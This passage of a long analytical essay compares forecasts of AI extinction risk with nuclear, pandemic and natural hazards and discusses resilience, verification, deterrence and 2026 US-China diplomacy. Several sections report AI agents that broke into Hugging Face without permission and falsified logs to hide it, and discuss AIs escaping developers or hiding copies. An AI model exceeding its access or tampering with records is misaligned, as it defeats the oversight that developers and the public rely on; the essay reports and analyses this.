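| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural hazards | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |

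Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The order reverses because, by their estimates, about one AI catastrophe in six would kill nearly everyone, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54 (last column). This ratio is a rough stand-in for e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, and it is higher for AI, as supporters of a separate class would expect.

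The superforecasters provide the fairest comparison because the same people judged both hazards. The AI experts gave an even higher ratio of extinction to catastrophe for AI, but there were only about 30 of them, and people who choose to work on a danger may be more inclined than others to believe in its worst outcomes. Experts in general also gave a high ratio for all causes combined, with medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

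The row for other natural hazards, such as asteroids, weakens the link between a high ratio and general capability, because a hazard with a single mechanism can also have a fairly high ratio. An impact that killed nearly everyone would not have to be vastly larger than one that killed 10% of humanity. Superforecasters still put AI's ratio at about twice that of these natural hazards.

### Why the ratio is only a proxy

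The median estimates for catastrophe and extinction may come from different people, so dividing one by the other can give a figure that few participants would accept, as with these three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Median | 10% | 0.9% | 5% |

Dividing the median extinction estimate by the median catastrophe estimate gives 9%, but the median of the forecasters' own ratios is 5%. A proper test would start with each forecaster's ratio.

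People also find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and the tournament's forecasts for earlier dates suggest that this affected the results. The next table shows the same ratio for three dates.

| Date | AI, according to AI experts | AI, according to superforecasters | Nuclear war, according to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2050 | 22% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2100 | 25% | 18% | 1.9% |

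AI's ratio should rise if later systems will be more capable of turning a catastrophe into extinction. But the ratio for nuclear war also rises about ninefold, and there is no equally obvious reason why a nuclear war in the 2090s should be so much deadlier than one in the 2020s. Some of the increase may come from how people choose between numbers such as 0.001% and 0.01%. It is safer to compare the two hazards at the same date, and at each date AI's ratio is five to ten times that for nuclear war.

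The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower ratios for AI. The ratio for 2100 was about 5% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 8% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people).

Like Cotton-Barratt's formula, the ratio leaves out existential catastrophes that some people survive. This omission probably matters more for AI than for nuclear war, because permanent loss of control is a large part of the case for treating AI separately.

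Finally, the forecasters had no data on how AI catastrophes end and had to rely on arguments, such as the difficulty of reaching remote communities and, according to Hadshar, the counterargument that an AI might need to succeed only once. The tenfold difference therefore shows that even a fairly sceptical group found the argument for a higher ceiling persuasive, but it isn't independent evidence that the argument is right.

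### Would better forecasters settle it?

AI experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about what AGI would do, not when it would arrive. After the tournament, the Institute asked some participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and still six times as high after it.

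Longer discussion did little to narrow the disagreement over AI risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Forecasting track records don't show that people who are worried about existential risk predict better or worse than those who aren't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. A related article from the Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found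 no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

The error about AI progress gives some reason to raise the lower estimates, since AGI that arrives sooner has more of the century in which it could cause a disaster. But predicting that a system will pass a mathematics test is very different from predicting what it will do to people.

### Newer forecasts

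The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe was that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. It described one future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The middle column below, which assumes neither future, comes from Insider.gr's version of a Bloomberg article.

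| Date | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, no assumption | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Without assuming either future, the median superforecaster put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.4%. That is close to the 2.13% given in 2022, despite the progress in AI since then. The experts gave 5%, well below the 12% given in 2022, but different experts answered, so the drop doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. These forecasts are for catastrophe rather than extinction, so they can't be used to update the ratio.

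Experts' estimates of AI's share of all catastrophic risk depend on how fast AI progresses. The median expert attributed about 30% of the risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid. Some who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming part of every path to catastrophe, so the same disaster could be counted under two headings.

The estimates also fall sharply as the disaster gets larger. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, but a 2% chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by that date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the examples given of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths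 or $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cost more than that, so we can infer almost nothing about extinction from such results.

### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses and analysed answers from 1,580 researchers. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%.

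Answers varied widely around the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The survey can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3% for extinction, because its question also covers disempowerment and sets no date.

The wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. The researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they didn't estimate a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2098. The two questions differ in detail, but those differences don't obviously explain a 56-year gap.

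Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The low response rate could also skew the results toward that perspective if people who worry about extinction are more willing to fill in such a survey. But Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

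Respondents worried more about other harms, with 83% reporting substantial or extreme concern about AI that spreads false information and 46% about powerful AI with the wrong goals. These answers don't contradict the 10%, since someone can think a disaster fairly unlikely and still give it a one-in-ten chance. But because the survey asked only about AI, it can't show whether AI is a greater danger than nuclear war or pandemics.

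A figure of 10% has also become something of a convention. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among researchers in the 2023 survey. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. People can also repeat a familiar number, and ten experts who repeat one another's 10% provide less evidence than ten who each worked it out.

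### Named estimates from 2026

Several researchers gave estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

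Paul Christiano, another well-known AI safety researcher, gave no percentage. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His warning is broader than Hubinger's, which concerns only extinction.

Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

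LeCun also thinks that any figure is a wild guess, but his own guess is low. Axios quotes him as calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He seems to reject Ord's ranking outright, though he may only be comparing extinction through AI with a nuclear war that leaves survivors. The superforecasters of 2022 would have agreed with that comparison, since they gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance and extinction through AI a 0.38% chance. But they still thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone.

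### What lies behind the numbers

Nuclear weapons have the clearest record of harm. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and governments have since carried out more than 2,000 tests, so nobody doubts that the weapons work. There have been near misses too. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

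But this record says surprisingly little about how likely a large nuclear war is. The United States and the Soviet Union have both had atomic bombs since 1949, and in the 77 years since then no two countries have fought a nuclear war. Let r be the yearly chance of one, and assume that it has stayed the same. The chance of 77 peaceful years is then:

(1 − r)⁷⁷

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were about 3.8%, the chance of having avoided one since 1945 would be about 5%, so any yearly risk up to that level fits the record reasonably well. At 3.8% a year, a nuclear war before 2100 would be almost certain, and at 0.01% it would be very unlikely. Near misses are a reason to doubt the lowest figures, but estimates of how many people would survive still depend on disputed models of soot and famine.

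Natural pandemics have a much longer record. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 300,000 years of disease. If natural pandemics had more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than 5%. That limit is about 0.1% per century, and both Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' are below it. This reasoning has a weakness, because only a species that survived could do the calculation. Today's risk may also differ from past risk, because people travel much faster than their ancestors did but also have vaccines.

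Engineered pandemics have no such record. The biology of infection is well understood, and there have been laboratory accidents and attacks with natural pathogens, but nobody has released a designed pathogen that spread around the world.

Climate scientists have measurements, and models they have been able to check. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2007 with the warming that followed. Fourteen were accurate once they allowed for differences between expected and actual emissions. This is good evidence about how the climate responds to warming on the scale seen so far, but weaker evidence about a planet 10 °C hotter, and weaker still about whether societies would survive there.

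For AI, the evidence consists of general arguments, laboratory tests and, since 2026, some incidents outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. There were about 700 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times. Insider.gr reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what the agents were doing, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. In each case, a developer's own agents reached outside systems without permission.

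These incidents are AI's closest equivalent to the false alarm of 1983. They confirm two fears that critics had called speculative, that agents would exceed their limits and that large numbers of them would cooperate in doing so. But in 1983 one wrong decision could have launched weapons that governments had already tested. The agents of 2026 broke into computers, and nobody has shown how they could have gone from there to killing everyone or taking permanent control. Axios reports that experts generally agree current systems are not capable of either.

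How surprising such an incident was limits how much it should change an estimate. A forecaster might think extinction would require agents to exceed their limits, and might have put the chance of their doing so at 50% at the start of 2026. If she now considers it certain and leaves her probabilities for the remaining steps unchanged, her estimate of extinction doubles. A forecaster who had already put the chance at 95% would raise her estimate of extinction by only about 5%. Someone who moves from 0.1% to 10% because of the incidents must therefore have also changed their mind about other steps.

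Estimates differ most for the hazards with the least historical evidence. For nuclear war, Ord's figure of 0.1% is only 1.4 times the superforecasters' median for extinction. His figure is 26 times theirs for AI and more than 300 times theirs for engineered pandemics. Ord used a broader definition and looked 20 years further ahead, which would explain some of the gap, but he did so for all three hazards. Weak evidence therefore doesn't set AI apart from engineered pandemics.

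### Can anyone check the estimates?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that predictions of extinction don't meet the standards of science. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She thinks predictions that can't be tested this way come to resemble religious arguments.

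Some of the estimates are easier to test than others. Suppose someone can't decide between Williams's 70% within three years and a figure of 1%, and gives each an even chance of being right. If three years pass safely without regulation or a slowdown, that outcome had a 30% chance under the first estimate and a 99% chance under the second. Her confidence in the 70% should fall to:

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.99) ≈ 23%

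A safe decade would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. It has a 90% chance if he is right and a 99% chance if the true figure is 1%, so someone who was 50% confident in his figure beforehand would still be 48% confident afterward. Williams's estimate applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down, so if they do act, a safe decade would not test it.

Khlaaf's objection is therefore fair to most of the estimates, but it applies to other hazards as well as AI. Nobody will ever confirm that the chance of extinction through nuclear war was 0.074% rather than 0.74%. For every hazard, researchers can check only the steps that would lead to extinction. They can measure how much soot a burning city produces, and whether AI agents stay within their limits or help novices to make a virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist and biologist at Carnegie Mellon University,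 made a claim about one such step that laboratories can test. He told Scripps News that building a deadly virus is like assembling Lego without instructions, because one error in the order or temperature can ruin the whole.

Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, takes a middle position. He accepts that researchers can analyse a danger with no past cases by studying its mechanisms and asking experts. But he wants forecasters to state their assumptions and say what would change their minds, and he sees no defensible basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. He also warns against multiplying guessed probabilities for each step in a scenario, since the uncertainties may be linked. For instance, an AI clever enough to escape its developers would also be more likely to succeed at the later steps.

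Yudkowsky had answered the complaint about missing data long before, in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He granted that there are no statistics for AI like those for asteroid strikes, and no well-tested theory like the physics that rules out certain laboratory disasters. He argued that this makes AI more worrying, because asteroid statistics show that large impacts are rare and there is no comparable evidence that AI disasters are rare.

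He is right that ignorance is no reason to assume a low risk. It is no reason to assume a high one either, and the lack of data by itself can't tell anyone whether to believe 20% or 0.12%, the two estimates from the Institute's group of 22. The best response to such a disagreement is some kind of average. If each group has an even chance of being right, the average risk is about 10%. If the concerned group has only one chance in ten of being right, it is still about 2%:

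0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%

The sceptics' figure hardly affects the result, which depends almost entirely on how much weight the concerned group deserves. Their forecasting record doesn't settle that, so it has to be decided by judging their arguments.

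## Does the difference change what should be done?

Governments have to choose protections before anyone knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. They already know a lot about protecting people from war, disease and famine, and some of those methods would also help against AI. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from spreading, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. If resilience failed against AI but worked against the other risks, that would be a practical reason to class AI separately.

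### Food, vaccines and refuges

Stored food keeps people alive after a nuclear war whoever started it. About 0.6 kg of grain a day provides 2,100 calories, roughly what a person needs. Feeding 8 billion people for a year would therefore take:

8 billion × 0.6 kg × 365 ≈ 1.75 billion tonnes

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization has put the world's cereal stocks at a little under 900 million tonnes in recent years, or about six months' food. If an AI tricked a government into a nuclear war and then did nothing more, that grain would save as many lives as it would after an accidental one.

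Vaccines would help less against an attacker that kept releasing new pathogens, because each vaccine protects against a particular one. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An attacker that released a new pathogen every 30 days would have three more in circulation by then. Clean indoor air and good masks would help against any airborne pathogen, including a new one.

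Refuges are the clearest example of what changes when the danger can adapt. They protect people by letting them wait until the danger has passed, which doesn't work if an opponent keeps looking for them. Suppose people build 1,000 sealed refuges, each with a 1% chance of surviving a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, at least one refuge almost certainly survives, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose every refuge survives the first attack, but an AI finds a tenth of the remaining ones each year. About 349 are left after ten years, and probably none after a century.

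That argument applies only to an AI that wants everyone dead and is able to search for survivors. In many AI catastrophes nobody would search for them, for instance if a person used an obedient system to design a virus. If, to use invented numbers, half of the existential risk from AI takes this form, and better preparation would prevent 40% of those cases from becoming permanent, then preparation would reduce the total existential risk from AI by 20%. Preparation would help less against AI than against the older hazards, but it would still be worthwhile.

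The ability to function without AI is a form of resilience that matters more for AI risk than for any other risk. If a country's hospitals, banks and power companies could work for a month without AI, its government could switch off data centres on mere suspicion without crippling essential services. Stockpiles of food and medicine don't provide this ability. Some ordinary preparations could even help a hostile system. For example, it could use a register of refuges and their supplies to find survivors, just as a rescue team would.

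### Detecting and containing an attack

Health workers can find an outbreak early by testing sewage for traces of a virus. The virus can't tamper with the results, but an AI might tamper with the records used to monitor it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Monitoring AI systems therefore requires records that the systems can't alter. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

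Containment has a similar weakness. A system that runs only on known computers is easier to contain than a virus, because its developer can cut the power. Once it has copied itself elsewhere, someone has to find every copy. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that shutting down a hostile AI would be harder than it sounds, partly because of its possible advantages in hacking and persuasion. He thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. He wants companies to slow down now, until they have the security and management to stop later if they must.

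If response and resilience are both weaker against a system that adapts, it matters more to prevent anyone from building or releasing a dangerous system. People who think governments can do this often point to nuclear arms control.

### What can inspectors count?

Nuclear inspectors check physical things. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount someone could make a bomb from, and its inspectors weigh such material, seal containers and install cameras. Before it expired, New START let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's missiles, bombers and warheads up to 18 times a year.

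A trained AI model is a computer file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who was ahead.

Inspectors could count chips, however. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in training new frontier models, enforced through hardware. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain the plan in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train such models to making "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but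 lack operations needed for efficient training. The researchers think this could work because training needs enormous infrastructure and a few companies dominate the chip supply.

Under the plan, people could still use existing models, and so misuse them. Governments would also have to deal with the training chips that companies already own. A further problem could grow over ten years, because programmers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 550 after five years and three after ten. The amount of uranium in a bomb has not fallen at such a rate. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers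 could run fewer large experiments, but inspectors might eventually have to look for far fewer than 100,000 chips.

Countries may ban only the part of an activity that they can verify, as they did with nuclear testing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its lessons for AI with the talks of early 1963, when the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban differed only in the number of inspections allowed each year. The United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. Inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. That August the two countries and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground for decades. A forbidden training run inside an ordinary data centre might be as hard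 to identify as those underground tests.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that regulators can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Inspecting development may indeed be easier than judging the finished model, as long as inspectors know where it is happening.

AI shares these difficulties with biological weapons, and in this respect it resembles them more than it resembles nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

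### Who gains from holding back?

Countries also need a reason to agree to limits. Suppose two countries can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a country, sharing the technology after both hold back is worth 70, and losing is worth 20. Any race carries a chance r that humans lose control, which is worth 0 to both countries. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

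| What the two countries do | Value to the first country if r is 10% | Value to the first country if r is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| Only the first races | 90 | 50 |
| Both race | 54 | 30 |
| Only the second races | 18 | 10 |

When the risk is 10%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both end up with 54 when they could have had 70 by holding back. When the risk is 50%, each country should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but race if it expects the other to race. With these values, racing stops being the better choice in every case once the risk passes 30%. Two governments that agreed the risk from superintelligence was above that level might need little more than reassurance that the other would hold back, while two that thought it was lower would need a way to punish cheating.

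Inspections could help even in the second case. Let d be the chance that one country discovers the other's secret project in time to start racing too. If r is 10%, cheating is worth 90 × (1 − d) + 54 × d, which is less than the 70 from holding back if d is above about 56%. Inspectors would therefore have to catch most violations early, but not all of them.

Governments have one reason to show more restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons, and one reason to show less. A government that builds more warheads chiefly threatens its enemies, whereas one that builds a misaligned superintelligence also threatens itself. But a country that already has enough warheads to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from a thousand more, while a lead in AI might be decisive. Rendall and colleagues list losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI as three separate dangers of competing.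 They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so.

Companies face the same choice. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anews reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Yet *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for general readers, concludes for a similar reason that a slowdown by one country alone would not work.

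### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed enforcing restraint with threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

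Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start by spying on it and secretly damaging its training runs. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres and power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that states are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and defend. They also proposed keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

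Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but sabotage of a rival's AI project has to come before the dangerous system exists. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubted that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough, agree on what would justify an attack, or be sure that sabotage would do more than delay the rival.

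An example shows how hard it would be to choose a target. Suppose that 2 of a country's 100 large data centres contain a forbidden project. A rival's spies correctly identify 90% of forbidden projects, but also raise a false alarm about 5% of innocent sites. On average they will flag 1.8 guilty sites and 4.9 innocent ones:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 4.9) ≈ 27%

Nearly three quarters of the flagged sites would be innocent. Bombing one could start a war, and waiting for better evidence might give the real project time to finish. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if that fear was unfounded.

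Deterrence can work without clear limits, since nuclear states have often been vague about what would provoke them. Governments that feared being sabotaged by mistake would also have a reason to admit inspectors, so the threat of sabotage might lead to the sort of agreement that is hard to reach through trust alone.

But MAIM deters governments rather than the AI itself. Nuclear deterrence depends on an opponent having cities or an army that it doesn't want to lose. Attackers could threaten an AI that relied on a few data centres, but one with hidden copies in many countries might offer no target worth threatening. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, sabotage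 could at most postpone the danger.

### What governments did in 2026

The United States and China have borrowed mainly from the modest measures of arms control, such as the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

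The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why a hotline might be needed. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The two sides would have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Neither government can warn the other about an accident that a company has kept to itself. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China's technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

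Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The article also reports that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons.

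TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult in any case. Human control is harder to verify than the number of missiles in a silo, because even an officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is "involved".

The September agreement included a promise to hold another exchange in the dialogue by November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but press accounts do not describe a separate session of the dialogue there. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very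 unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Export limits are the most forceful measure so far. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and that China objected. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to found the group that coordinates export controls on nuclear material, even though they were rivals, whereas the chip limits are one rival's attempt to hold back the other. They may slow Chinese AI, but they don't restrict what American companies build, and they could give China another reason to make its own chips, which American rules wouldn't cover.

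Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted safety rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Proposals inside the United States go further than anything the two governments have agreed on. Amodei has outlined a law that would put independent evaluators inside AI companies, in much the same role as resident arms inspectors, and might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI.

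### Weaknesses that the hazards share

Some critics think that the argument about which hazard is special draws attention away from what the hazards have in common. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger, such as a virus. Vulnerability means weaknesses that make a society likely to succumb, such as distrust of health officials. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach those weaknesses. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards, although many dull failures together could end just as badly. They add that a simple technical remedy can do harm if politicians use it as an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

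AI is one of their main examples. They accept that work on controlling a superintelligence is necessary, but point out that much less capable systems could weaken nuclear deterrence by revealing where a country hides its weapons. Protecting against one risk can also increase another. AI surveillance might stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but also give a dictator the means to crush all opposition.

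Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small group with unusual beliefs about technology and the far future had shaped the study of existential risk. They wanted researchers to study vulnerability, exposure and people's responses alongside hazards, and they wanted the public to have more say in which risks to accept. They also feared that talk of extinction would make extreme measures, such as worldwide surveillance, seem reasonable. Putting AI in a separate class could have that effect if governments took it to mean that ordinary legal limits no longer applied.

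The benefit of fixing weaknesses that hazards share depends on which hazards share them. Suppose that AI carries an existential risk of 6%, pandemics 2% and nuclear war 1%, with no overlap. Halving the AI risk would remove 3 percentage points. Fixing a weakness common to all three would remove 4.5 points if it halved each risk. If the weakness affected only pandemics and nuclear war, halving those two risks would remove 1.5 points.

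Poor computer security and distrust between governments are probably shared weaknesses, since they would make an AI takeover, a pandemic and a nuclear crisis all harder to handle. But a shortage of stored food would matter a great deal after a nuclear war and hardly at all if an AI took control without killing anyone. The critics have good reason to object when people stop at the name of the hazard. Their own method still requires distinguishing between hazards, though, because researchers have to work out how a hazard would cause harm to find out which weaknesses matter for it.

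### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also complain that treating AI as a unique threat to humanity makes people neglect the harm it already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of this argument from the press. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, for example, argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race each other and lets technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru questioned the motives of people who warn about AI while investing heavily in it.

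Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument in two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies focus attention on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that if such discussion has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from these premises, so the argument succeeds if both are true.

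Swoboda and colleagues find the claim about investment weak. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and made people worry. More money wouldn't necessarily distract from present problems, because some of it could go to work on them. Many others who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement alongside executives had no company to protect.

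Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the effect on public opinion directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various AI risks worried them.

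In experiments, people who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as discrimination and false information. Participants were also much more concerned about those harms than about existential risks. The experiments found no sign that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

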